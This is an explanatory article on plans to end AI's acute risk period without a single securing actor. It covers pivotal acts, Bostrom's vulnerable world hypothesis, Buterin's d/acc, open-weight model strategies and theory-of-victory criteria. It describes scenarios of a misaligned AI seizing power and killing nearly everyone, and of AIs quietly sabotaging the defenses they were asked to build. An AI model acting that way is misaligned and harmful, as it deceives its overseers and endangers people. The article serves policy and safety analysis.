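# Distributed exits from AI risk with no single securing actor

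## What is a distributed exit from AI risk?

A distributed exit from AI risk is a way out of the most dangerous period of AI development without any single actor securing the result. Safety comes from many governments, companies, researchers and ordinary users protecting themselves and keeping one another in check. By contrast, most well-known plans for surviving advanced AI rely on one actor, such as a leading laboratory or a coalition of states, to end the danger and keep it from coming back.

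### The acute risk period

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the geopolitics of AI, points out that several American companies explicitly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject often call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Their worst fear is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A government or terrorist group might cause one by using AI as a weapon, or a misaligned AI might cause one by pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend. The acute risk period is the time when some actor could cause such a catastrophe by building or using AI and nothing reliably prevents it.

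The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, gave an influential account of why the acute risk period has to end. In *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that nobody yet knows what the best future looks like, and that anyone who rushes to lock one in will probably make terrible mistakes, so humanity needs a stable period in which to think. That can't begin until the acute risk period ends, because while AGI might destroy the world within a few decades, people would be making irreversible choices under time pressure.

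The argument so far does not specify who should end the danger. MIRI then described what it considered the most likely route to success, while allowing that there were others. In this scenario, a careful project with a technical lead would build a limited, safe AGI and use it to develop whatever technology ends the danger. The builder could be anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration.

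### Why one actor, and what it would do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, gave a blunter version five years later in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argues that ever weaker actors will become able to build AGI, because the chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. If the big laboratories all hold back, they only delay that outcome. Building a weak and harmless system doesn't help either, since someone else will build a strong one. In his view, the first holders of AGI must use it for something large enough to stop everyone else.

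Strategists use the term "pivotal act" for a single action, usually by the first holder of powerful AI, that prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. He does not propose doing this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. He thinks no act weak enough to be safe would work.

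MIRI has since turned from laboratories to governments. In its 2024 communications strategy, it said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. This plan still requires someone strong enough to stop everybody.

The usual yardstick for a single securing actor's strength is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that the holder must be able to keep this position indefinitely. A pivotal act is an action rather than a position, so an actor can perform one without holding a decisive strategic advantage. For example, a saboteur who wrecked every AI chip on Earth would have performed a pivotal act without being able to rule anyone.

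Whether AI can confer such an advantage is in dispute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects the arguments that it can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects that AI may speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months would be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. The leader might, for example, use cyberattacks to disable a rival's ability to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons for doubt. An AI that would overwhelm countries equipped with today's systems may not overwhelm a rival whose systems are only slightly behind. Catching up may also be easier than advancing the frontier, because the follower can learn from the leader's models. And military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which advanced AI does not provide by itself.

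Whether any actor can gain a decisive advantage matters for distributed plans. If none can, no laboratory or state can impose safety on its own, and the only option left is some arrangement among many actors. If one can, any balance among them lasts only until someone gains that advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes such a shift as international relations passing from anarchy to hierarchy.

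### Doing without an enforcer

The securing actor is whoever a plan relies on to end the danger and enforce the result. Strategists have proposed a leading laboratory, a single state, a coalition of states, an international institution or an AI system for this role.

In a distributed exit from AI risk, no single actor can stop every dangerous project on Earth. Supporters look to defensive technology, such as software with fewer security flaws or earlier detection of new diseases, to make attacks fail more often. They want wide access to AI, so that defenders have tools about as good as the attackers'. They also count on mutual checks, in which strong actors watch each other and resist any one of them that tries to dominate. A leading example is d/acc, a program in which the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes to speed up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

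Under a distributed exit, states would still enforce laws in their own territory and sign agreements with one another. A plan stops being distributed when its success depends on one body that can compel all the others.

Some proposals are close to that line. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that humanity has to change course but objects to having one agent make the whole change. His example is an "immune system" against runaway AI, including devices that could disable hardware with electromagnetic pulses. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. But whether an exit is distributed depends on who maintains the result afterwards, and a process with many participants can still leave one actor in charge.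 If a hundred states negotiated a treaty that created an inspectorate with power to close any data center, the inspectorate would be a single securing actor.

Critch argues against the single act largely because of how planning it affects people. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argues that a laboratory which plans to shut down its competitors by force will frighten them into racing harder and taking more risks, and that its own staff will come to distrust one another. Critch also argues that even if safe AGI in one place does not protect the world from unsafe AGI in another, it doesn't follow that the first laboratory must do the protecting, since it could show outsiders what its systems can do and win their help with regulation. One reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and that people who favor pivotal acts have already considered this option but doubt that outsiders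 will listen.

The complaint is fair, and it applies well beyond Critch. Many people expect that several countries and companies will have powerful AI at about the same time, but that forecast could come true whether or not the outcome is safe. Yudkowsky makes the same forecast and concludes from it that one actor must act before the others have powerful AI. A plan for many actors has to specify what they will do, why they would choose to do it, and what happens if one of them does not.

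### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the most developed statement of the problem a distributed exit faces, though it is about technology in general rather than AI in particular. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy.

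Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so only nine states have the weapon. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that building a bomb would be hard. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough to make one. Secrecy would have failed there, because other physicists would have discovered the method themselves, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass. Sooner or later some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

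The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe, for which he sketches a separate version of the hypothesis. The default condition is the present world order, and he defines it by three features:

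- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

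Under these conditions Bostrom distinguishes four ways for a technology to be a black ball.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first is safe from retaliation |
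| 2b | Very many actors each gain from a slightly harmful action, and the harms add up | A far more severe version of global warming |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off by accident | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

AI could fit more than one row. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes dangers that match two of the rows. AI developments could upset the balance of power between states, and the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking or virology could let rogue actors cause a catastrophe.

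Bostrom then asks what would make a vulnerable world stable. He rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and ruinous. Changing people's motives would do little against type 1. If one person in a million is murderous and impossible to deter, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide. He roughly estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number needed could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of potential attackers would matter only if the number needed fell within a narrow range.

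This leaves policing and governance. For policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed, and officers step in when it shows something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Such policing might stop a lone attacker, but it does nothing about states that have reasons to strike first. He calls for global governance strong enough to enforce restraint on them. He thinks a general ability to stabilize the world requires both policing and governance, and that together they would handle most vulnerabilities. They might have to be in place beforehand, since the warning could be as short as hours or days.

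Bostrom's argument about the vulnerable world hypothesis is conditional, though critics often read it as a flat call for mass surveillance. A commenter made this point in a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the hypothesis. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could entrench despots and that a captured world government could permanently end political progress, and he gives no overall verdict.

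Bostrom's remedy could in principle come from strong multilateral institutions, but he observes that a dominant superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would also be enough for stability. To answer this argument, a distributed plan with no securing actor has to get comparable protection from actors nobody commands, or show that the world needs less protection.

### Attack and defense

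Bostrom's own framework allows for such a plan because vulnerabilities can close. He writes that a period of danger ends once it becomes reasonably affordable to stop the technology from causing unacceptable damage. For example, if cheap shields against nuclear explosions existed, a world where nuclear bombs were easy to make would no longer need everyone to wear a surveillance camera.

The relevant quantity is the offense–defense balance, or how much effort and money a successful attack takes compared with a successful defense. In house burglary, for example, an ordinary lock is cheap and keeps most intruders out, so households can protect themselves with only occasional help from the police. If shops began to sell a five-dollar gadget that opened any lock in a second, the balance would shift toward burglars even if people were no more dishonest than before. Better locks might shift it back.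 If no lock could resist the gadget, burglary would be offense-dominant, meaning that attackers win even against well-prepared defenders of similar means. Householders would then have to rely on someone who could keep the gadget out of everyone's hands.

Bostrom favors developing protective technologies before the destructive ones they guard against, and he thinks even a little extra time can help. But he does not expect this to be enough where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where destruction still has an advantage over protection however far technology advances.

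## What do the proposals for a distributed exit contain?

The most detailed proposal is d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin first set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name is a response to "e/acc," the effective accelerationism movement, which wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm and thinks that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm. But he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up, which is why the "d" can stand for "differential." It can also stand for defense, decentralization or democracy.

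Buterin wrote the essay just after OpenAI's nonprofit board had tried and failed to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. He complains that too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that they will use it wisely. In online polls, he had also asked whether people would prefer a ten-year delay in advanced AI or a monopoly over it. In all nine versions, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, most respondents chose the delay. The samples were small and self-selected, so they show little about public opinion.

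### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into the physical and the digital, and then divides each in two.

Large-scale physical defense includes missile shields, but he thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so tools that let communities live without long supply chains could save many lives. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war.

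Biological defense aims to make it hard for diseases to spread. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021, has paid for work on germ-killing ultraviolet light, air filters, cheap tests and vaccines, and requires the results to be open source. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates that better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and a stronger immune response in the airways by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease whose carriers would each have infected 15 people would then die out, because each would infect fewer than one on average. These factors are rough guesses that assume nearly everyone adopts the measures, and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined reduction. At a factor of 10, measles would still spread, since a carrier typically infects 12 to 18 people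 in a population without immunity.

On the digital side, he uses "cyber defense" for cases where people can easily agree on who the attacker is, such as someone breaking into a bank account. His examples include browsers that isolate an application from the rest of the computer and secure chips inside phones. He also favors zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove, for instance, that they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.

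"Info defense" covers cases where reasonable people may disagree about who is attacking, as with misinformation. His favorite example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches corrections to posts. Its algorithm favors notes that users across the political spectrum approve of, rather than the most popular ones.

Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), describes how these tools might work in a 2042 pandemic. Pocket air testers receive an update that lets them detect the new virus, and medical facilities can soon make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Most people do nothing unusual because filters already clean the air around them. About 60 percent follow simple advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if infected. This is enough to end the outbreak within two months without a lockdown order.

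### Why defense is supposed to protect freedom

Buterin argues that societies can safely leave people alone when defense is easy. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy while chasing hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, there is less pressure to go after people who spread disease. In *My techno-optimism* he gives two historical examples. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and referendums, and in Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, many communities lived outside the control of any state. Mountains helped protect both. He describes the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite case.

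A medieval castle was also easy to defend, but it helped a lord rule the peasants around it. Buterin recognizes this problem in *d/acc*, where he says he wants defense like Switzerland's, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism." It therefore matters who controls the defenses as well as how well they work, because the operator of a missile shield can choose whom it protects, whereas an air filter protects everyone in the room.

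The same essay describes what goes wrong if one part of the program is missing. If people spread technology widely but neglect defense, they constantly risk a catastrophe, or someone posing as a protector and taking permanent control. If they build defenses but centralize them, the center may become a danger itself. Buterin points to Covid, when the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. If they try to stop technology altogether, whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead. He thinks restraint can work for a while, as it has with nuclear non-proliferation, but not forever.

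### Where Buterin thinks the path leads

These defenses could make the next century safer, but Buterin admits that they do not address superintelligence. Many people who oppose a single global AI project favor what he calls "polytheistic AI," in which many groups develop many AIs and none becomes far stronger than the rest. In *My techno-optimism* he doubts that this balance can last.

Buterin's doubts come partly from his work on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network whose developers try hard to avoid depending on any one program or company. A program called Prysm once had over 70 percent of the network, and its share fell below 45 percent only because people coordinated to reduce it. Buterin thinks a balance among AIs would be harder to maintain, since the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead quickly. Even if the balance held, he fears that humans would end up as pets.

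Buterin would rather have people merge with AI in stages. Developers would first build tools that keep a human involved at every step, such as image software in which an artist and an AI revise a picture together. Brain–computer interfaces would then cut the delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically or upload their minds to computers. He argues that something like this is necessary because, without a world government able to stop every small group with a few processors, someone will eventually build a superintelligence that people using tools by hand could not compete with.

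The first step of his plan includes air filters and secure phones, which people can use now and which are useful whatever happens with AI. The last step, merging with machines, depends on technology that doesn't yet exist and that would have to arrive before independent AIs become far more capable than humans.

### Armoring the sheep or hunting the wolves

Buterin developed his rule for choosing defenses in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI takes over the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by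 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

From this he concludes that defense should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Hunting down every threat would require a dominant power that watches everybody, like the one in many discussions of Bostrom's vulnerable world. Where no such power exists, states that try to hunt threats abroad are likely to alarm one another. If one exists, a powerful AI could take over its surveillance system and use it to attack. Protecting potential targets creates no central controls to seize, and the protection doesn't need to be perfect, because an AI that already has a comfortable position may not risk an attack that could partly fail.

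Buterin lists three preconditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not already control them. The AI must be unable to disable every country's or city's computer defenses at once. And it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to build defenses. He would also accept legal liability for AI harms and a way to pause most industrial AI hardware, as stopgaps to buy time.

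Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armor is better when it is available. But he points out that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because giving everyone body armor that would stop every attack isn't feasible. He would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the priority is making sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy, though it may be acceptable if some weaker ones are not.

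The comparison with murder has limits. Police usually catch a murderer after the killing, and society survives because most murderers kill few people. Catching the attacker afterward is little help against a weapon that could kill millions in one attack. Police also rely on a state's authority over everyone in its territory, and no such authority exists between states. Still, the example shows that armor can be too expensive or cumbersome to rely on, even for a threat everybody understands.

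Kokotajlo's other objection is harder to answer. In his scenario, the leading AI companies have absorbed or crushed their rivals before the attack, so people who want defenses have to get them from the same AIs that plan to defeat those defenses. Those AIs could run impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would work. Tom Davidson, an AI takeoff researcher, replied that human experts could list promising defenses themselves and become suspicious if the AI left out good ideas. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicious employees could build enough agreement to act. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of a few pages, showing who builds the defenses, when, and why the misaligned AIs fail to take over.

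The disagreement is largely about timing. Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could build countermeasures to any particular attack, but he fears that a company six months behind would build them too late. Buterin concedes much of this in *My response to AI 2027*, where he writes that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. The essay doesn't address his earlier worry that a balance among superintelligent AIs would be unstable.

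### AI in everyone's hands

The argument for spreading AI widely is older than d/acc. OpenAI's founders made it when they launched the company in December 2015. In an interview with Steven Levy that month, Elon Musk said the best defense against misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it, so that no small group would hold unusual power. Sam Altman expected many AIs to contain the occasional bad actor, just as ordinary people, most of them good, contain the few who are dangerous.

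Their private plan was less evenly distributed, because it required one organization to build general AI first and then share it. In a May 2015 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A month later he suggested that their lab create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals.

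The founders did not stay committed to open research for long. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from AI, but that the company did not have to share the science. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, which anyone could download and modify, but it has kept its strongest models closed. Anthropic and Google generally keep their strongest models closed too, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026).

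Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known recent case for open models in a July 2024 letter. LWN's *Zuckerberg* quotes his hope that open source would keep power from concentrating "in the hands of a small number of companies." He also argued that openness makes software safer. According to Time, he expected governments and large institutions to use AI against criminals who misuse open models. If everyone has models of a similar generation, whoever has more computing power should have the advantage.

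Altman relied on the good majority to contain bad actors, while Zuckerberg relied on stronger actors to police weaker ones. Zuckerberg's approach may work against a lone criminal with a downloaded model, but it offers little protection when the dangerous actor is a large state or company. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made this objection to Time, saying that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states could use such models to entrench their power.

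Meta soon became more cautious. In a July 2025 letter quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Zuckerberg said the company must be "careful about what we choose to open source." Nolan found that Meta mixed open and proprietary releases over the following year. In August 2026, Meta changed course again. It released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will be able to approve safety criteria for releases and check whether the releases meet them.

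In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay published with the new models, Zuckerberg argues for giving every person the ability to direct superintelligence. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* quotes his description of "balance of power as the foundation of safety." The Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, responds with a comparison to the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which a ruling family splits in two, both sides keep their dragons, and war follows. The comparison isn't evidence about AI, but it illustrates that Zuckerberg's argument doesn't explain why two sides with equally powerful weapons wouldn't fight.

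### Voluntary cooperation and federated power

In the book *Gaming the Future* (2022), Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson start from cooperation instead of weapons. They imagine a civilization of people and AIs that deal with one another only when each side expects to benefit. They want technology to make such dealings safer, for example through contracts that software can carry out and computer systems that give each program only the access it needs for its task.

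Voluntary exchange does not stop an attacker, so the proposal adds mutual defense. It responds to Bostrom's demand for surveillance by having many parties watch one another for signs of physical attack, instead of one authority watching everyone. New AIs would join this network and face the same checks as the other participants. The proposal is weakest when several parties notice an attacker but none is willing or able to stop it.

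*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and private enterprises, because these systems increasingly hold power of their own. It applies the constitutional principles of federalism and the separation of powers to divide authority so that each of the four can check the others. It relies more on law and less on technology than d/acc does. However, constitutional checks within a country usually depend on courts whose rulings officials obey, and no court has comparable power over rival states.

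### Who acts, who pays and where it ends

| Proposal | Who acts | Who pays | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/acc | Builders of defensive tools, local authorities and users | Donors, public-goods funds and some businesses | Easy defense, then humans merged with AI |
| OpenAI's 2015 plan | One lab, then everyone who uses its AI | Wealthy backers | Many AIs that contain the few dangerous ones |
| Meta's open models | One company, then users and large institutions | Meta | Personal superintelligence and a balance of power |
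| *Gaming the Future* | People and AIs that choose to cooperate | Mostly the participants | An open-ended network of cooperation and mutual defense |
| *The Digital Gorilla* | People, states, companies and AI systems | Presumably taxpayers and companies | Lasting checks and balances |

Funding is a weak point in several of these plans. Cleaner air and secure software help people who never paid for them, so private companies tend to provide too little of them. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) raised this problem in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, two days after Buterin's first essay. He treats safety as an undersupplied public good and observes that Buterin leaves open which changes to markets would pay for it.

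In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes improving how donors fund public goods. One method, quadratic funding, sets a project's funding by adding up the square roots of the gifts it receives and squaring the total. A project that gets $1 each from 100 people is due $10,000, or less if the matching fund runs short, while a project that gets $100 from one person receives only that $100. This rewards broad support, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest in which unglamorous software gets nothing. In his newer method, deep funding, jurors compare pairs of projects by how much each contributed to a particular result, and AI models extend those judgments to thousands of other comparisons. Both methods allocate money that someone still has to supply.

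The plans for wide access have depended on a few large funders. OpenAI launched as a noncommercial research project, and its backers pledged up to $1 billion (Fortune, 2015). Developing frontier AI turned out to cost far more, and the company sought investors. Meta can give models away while doing so suits its business, and it has changed its policy twice. It can't take back the copies people have downloaded, but nothing obliges it to release its next model.

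Buterin's plan would end with people merging with AI, after which they would no longer depend on a balance between themselves and separate, smarter machines. The other plans have no final step, so their participants would have to maintain the balance for as long as powerful AI exists.

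## Do these plans count as theories of victory?

Whether an open-ended balance is good enough depends on what a plan for surviving AI has to achieve. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, set out a standard in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024). In warfare, a theory of victory describes the conditions for winning and a broad strategy for achieving them. For AI, Convergence Analysis equates winning with existential security, a state in which existential risk is negligible indefinitely, or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully.

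One reason to adopt such a standard is that aiming for one good outcome may be easier than avoiding many bad ones. Chess beginners, for example, often find it easier to learn one arrangement of pieces that works against most opponents than to study every opening trap separately. Another reason is that people working on one danger may undermine work on another if nobody says which end state they want.

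### What the standard requires

Convergence Analysis proposes five criteria:

- The end state must be secure. Risk has to stay negligible for a very long time, with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years.
- The end state must keep options open. It can't lock humanity into a dystopia, or even a mediocre future, before people have had time to reflect.
- The strategy must be plausible. A plan to persuade every major AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily would fail here.
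- The strategy must prescribe action. Hoping that AI progress will hit some unforeseen technical barrier doesn't count, because nobody can act on it.
- The whole theory must be robust, meaning that it works in every plausible scenario, whether AI improves quickly or slowly. This will probably take a set of conditional plans for different scenarios.

Nuclear deterrence does not meet this standard. The essay acknowledges that no country has used a nuclear weapon destructively since 1945, but argues that mutually assured destruction works only while nuclear powers act rationally. A deluded leader, or one willing to die, might launch anyway. The same objection applies to any distributed plan in which AI-equipped rivals hold back only because they fear retaliation.

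The essay then considers three candidates. One is an indefinite moratorium on advanced AI, which would need international institutions with effective control over computing power. Another is an "AI Leviathan," a single AI system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce security. The third, defensive acceleration, is the only one that might not need an enforcer. It has no nuclear counterpart, because a nuclear weapon can't stop another already on its way, whereas AI can improve defense as well as attack.

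Convergence Analysis thinks defensive acceleration would produce a good end state if it worked. Risk could become negligible, and dangerous technologies would be delayed until defenses were ready rather than banned forever. It is less confident in the strategy, because private companies lead AI development and profit does not reliably steer them toward defense. It can also be hard to know in advance whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders. The essay calls defensive acceleration "plausible, but challenging" and suggests that it may work better alongside another plan, such as a moratorium.

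The essay's version is also less distributed than Buterin's because it calls for governments to fund defensive research, reward companies that pursue it and ban offensive technologies outright. If those bans had to hold worldwide, states would have the same incentives to cheat as under a moratorium, and the plan might need an enforcer.

### How the distributed plans score

The table applies the five criteria to d/acc, to wide access to AI and to a balance of power.

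| Criterion | d/acc | Wide access | Balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure end state | Passes if defense stays ahead everywhere | Fails unless AI favors defenders | Fails unless something keeps the balance stable |
| Open options | Mostly passes | Mixed, since nobody can recall released models | Passes while the balance lasts |
| Plausible strategy | Disputed | Easy to start, hard to fund | Plausible for now, doubtful later |
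| Prescribes action | Partly | For developers only | Underspecified |
| Robust | Weak if AI advances very fast | Weak if attack is easy | Fails if one actor gains a decisive advantage |

The security case for d/acc depends entirely on defense staying ahead of offense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats defensive technology as one way the dangerous period could end, but predicts that it won't continuously outpace offensive technology across all relevant domains, and recommends halting AI development instead. The standard is so hard to meet because it covers every domain, and a country with excellent air filters but insecure power stations would still be in danger.

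Wide access gives both attackers and defenders better tools, so it makes the world safer only if defenders gain more from them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" strategy whose supporters want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, and argue that releasing models openly creates no real security threat because AI favors defense. Hendrycks and colleagues call this strategy neither credible nor coherent. Their own proposal also involves several powers, but it combines deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

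A balance of power has a different weakness, which is that it may not last. One reader of the *theory of victory* essay proposed adding a world with a few major powers that avoid conflict because they get along or fear mutual destruction. Another replied that the powers would race toward more capable AI and the arrangement would last only a few years. Neither offered evidence, but the proposal needs a reason why the balance would survive each new technology.

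A balance of power does best at keeping options open, because nobody can impose a future on everyone else. But competition can also take choices away, a danger Nora Ammann calls "competitive erosion" in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (2026). Rivals hand more and more control to AI because each would fall behind by refusing, until people can no longer steer the result. The last step of Buterin's plan could have a similar effect if people had to merge with machines to remain competitive, because those who preferred to stay as they were would have little choice.

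### Is the strategy plausible?

A commenter on the essay rejected defensive acceleration as unworkable with known technology. The commenter argued that a single powerful AI outside anyone's control could launch an attack that kills most of humanity, and that many equally powerful defending AIs would not stop it. The commenter would reconsider if someone invented better defenses, but did not expect that to happen and preferred an AI Leviathan.

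The objection is too broad because the commenter did not say which technologies make defense hopeless. Against airborne disease, for example, filters and masks already exist, and the main obstacles are money and adoption. D/acc is also a program for inventing defenses, so their absence today doesn't refute it. Still, where nobody yet knows how to defend against a danger, the plan relies on a future invention, which is uncomfortably close to hoping for luck.

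A theory of victory has to get people through the transition as well as describe a safe world at the end of it, so even a correct forecast that defense will eventually win would not be enough. Dan Lahav, in *The End-State Fallacy* (2026), warns against assuming that the next few years will resemble the long-run equilibrium, because AI is currently scaling attack faster than defense. Lahav runs Irregular, an AI security company with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between the near term and the long run still matters.

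Plausibility also depends partly on what governments believe. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on strategy between states, argues that rational, well-informed and mutually confident states would cooperate rather than fight for dominance. It also argues that actual states don't consider cooperating because a stable defense seems technically impossible to them. If that is right, a convincing demonstration of defensive technology could make the strategy more plausible.

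### What if AI advances quickly?

In *d/acc*, Buterin says the most compelling objection to his first essay was that building defenses might work if strong AI were half a century away, but perhaps not if AGI arrives in three years and superintelligence three years after that.

His answer combines his two stopgaps, liability and a hardware pause, into the kind of conditional plan that Convergence Analysis recommends. He would start with liability, but if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware could carry a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies sign an approval every week. The approval would cover all such machines at once, so nobody could quietly exempt a favored army or company.

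This makes d/acc more robust but less distributed. Any one of the three bodies could shut down most industrial AI by refusing to sign, so in an emergency the plan would rely on something close to a securing actor. It also wouldn't work for long, since Buterin expects whatever requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

### Who is supposed to act?

A plan addressed to everyone may leave each person waiting for somebody else to act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how experts would divide the work. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks. They rated how vulnerable different groups were to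 each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it, on scales from 1 to 5.

Developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similarly high ratings. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received a 2 or 3, although experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

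Saeri and colleagues write that if many actors add safeguards, one may catch what another misses. But sharing responsibility can also leave no one responsible, which they call an "accountability sink." The experts did not rate how likely this is, so it is the researchers' interpretation rather than a survey finding. The researchers conclude that developers and governments should keep primary responsibility, and that other actors should add protection rather than replace them.

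The study counts against plans that leave safety mostly to users. It also suggests that developers and governments may fail together, because competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage and gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker rules. It does not show that safety requires a single securing actor, since there are many governments and several leading developers. It also did not cover which safeguards would work.

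D/acc has a partial solution. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests holding the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI hijacks it to cause catastrophic harm. A hospital or power company would then have a reason to secure its computers, even without coordinating with anyone else. The proposal specifies who should act and why. However, Buterin concedes that liability would not reach militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Most companies also could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

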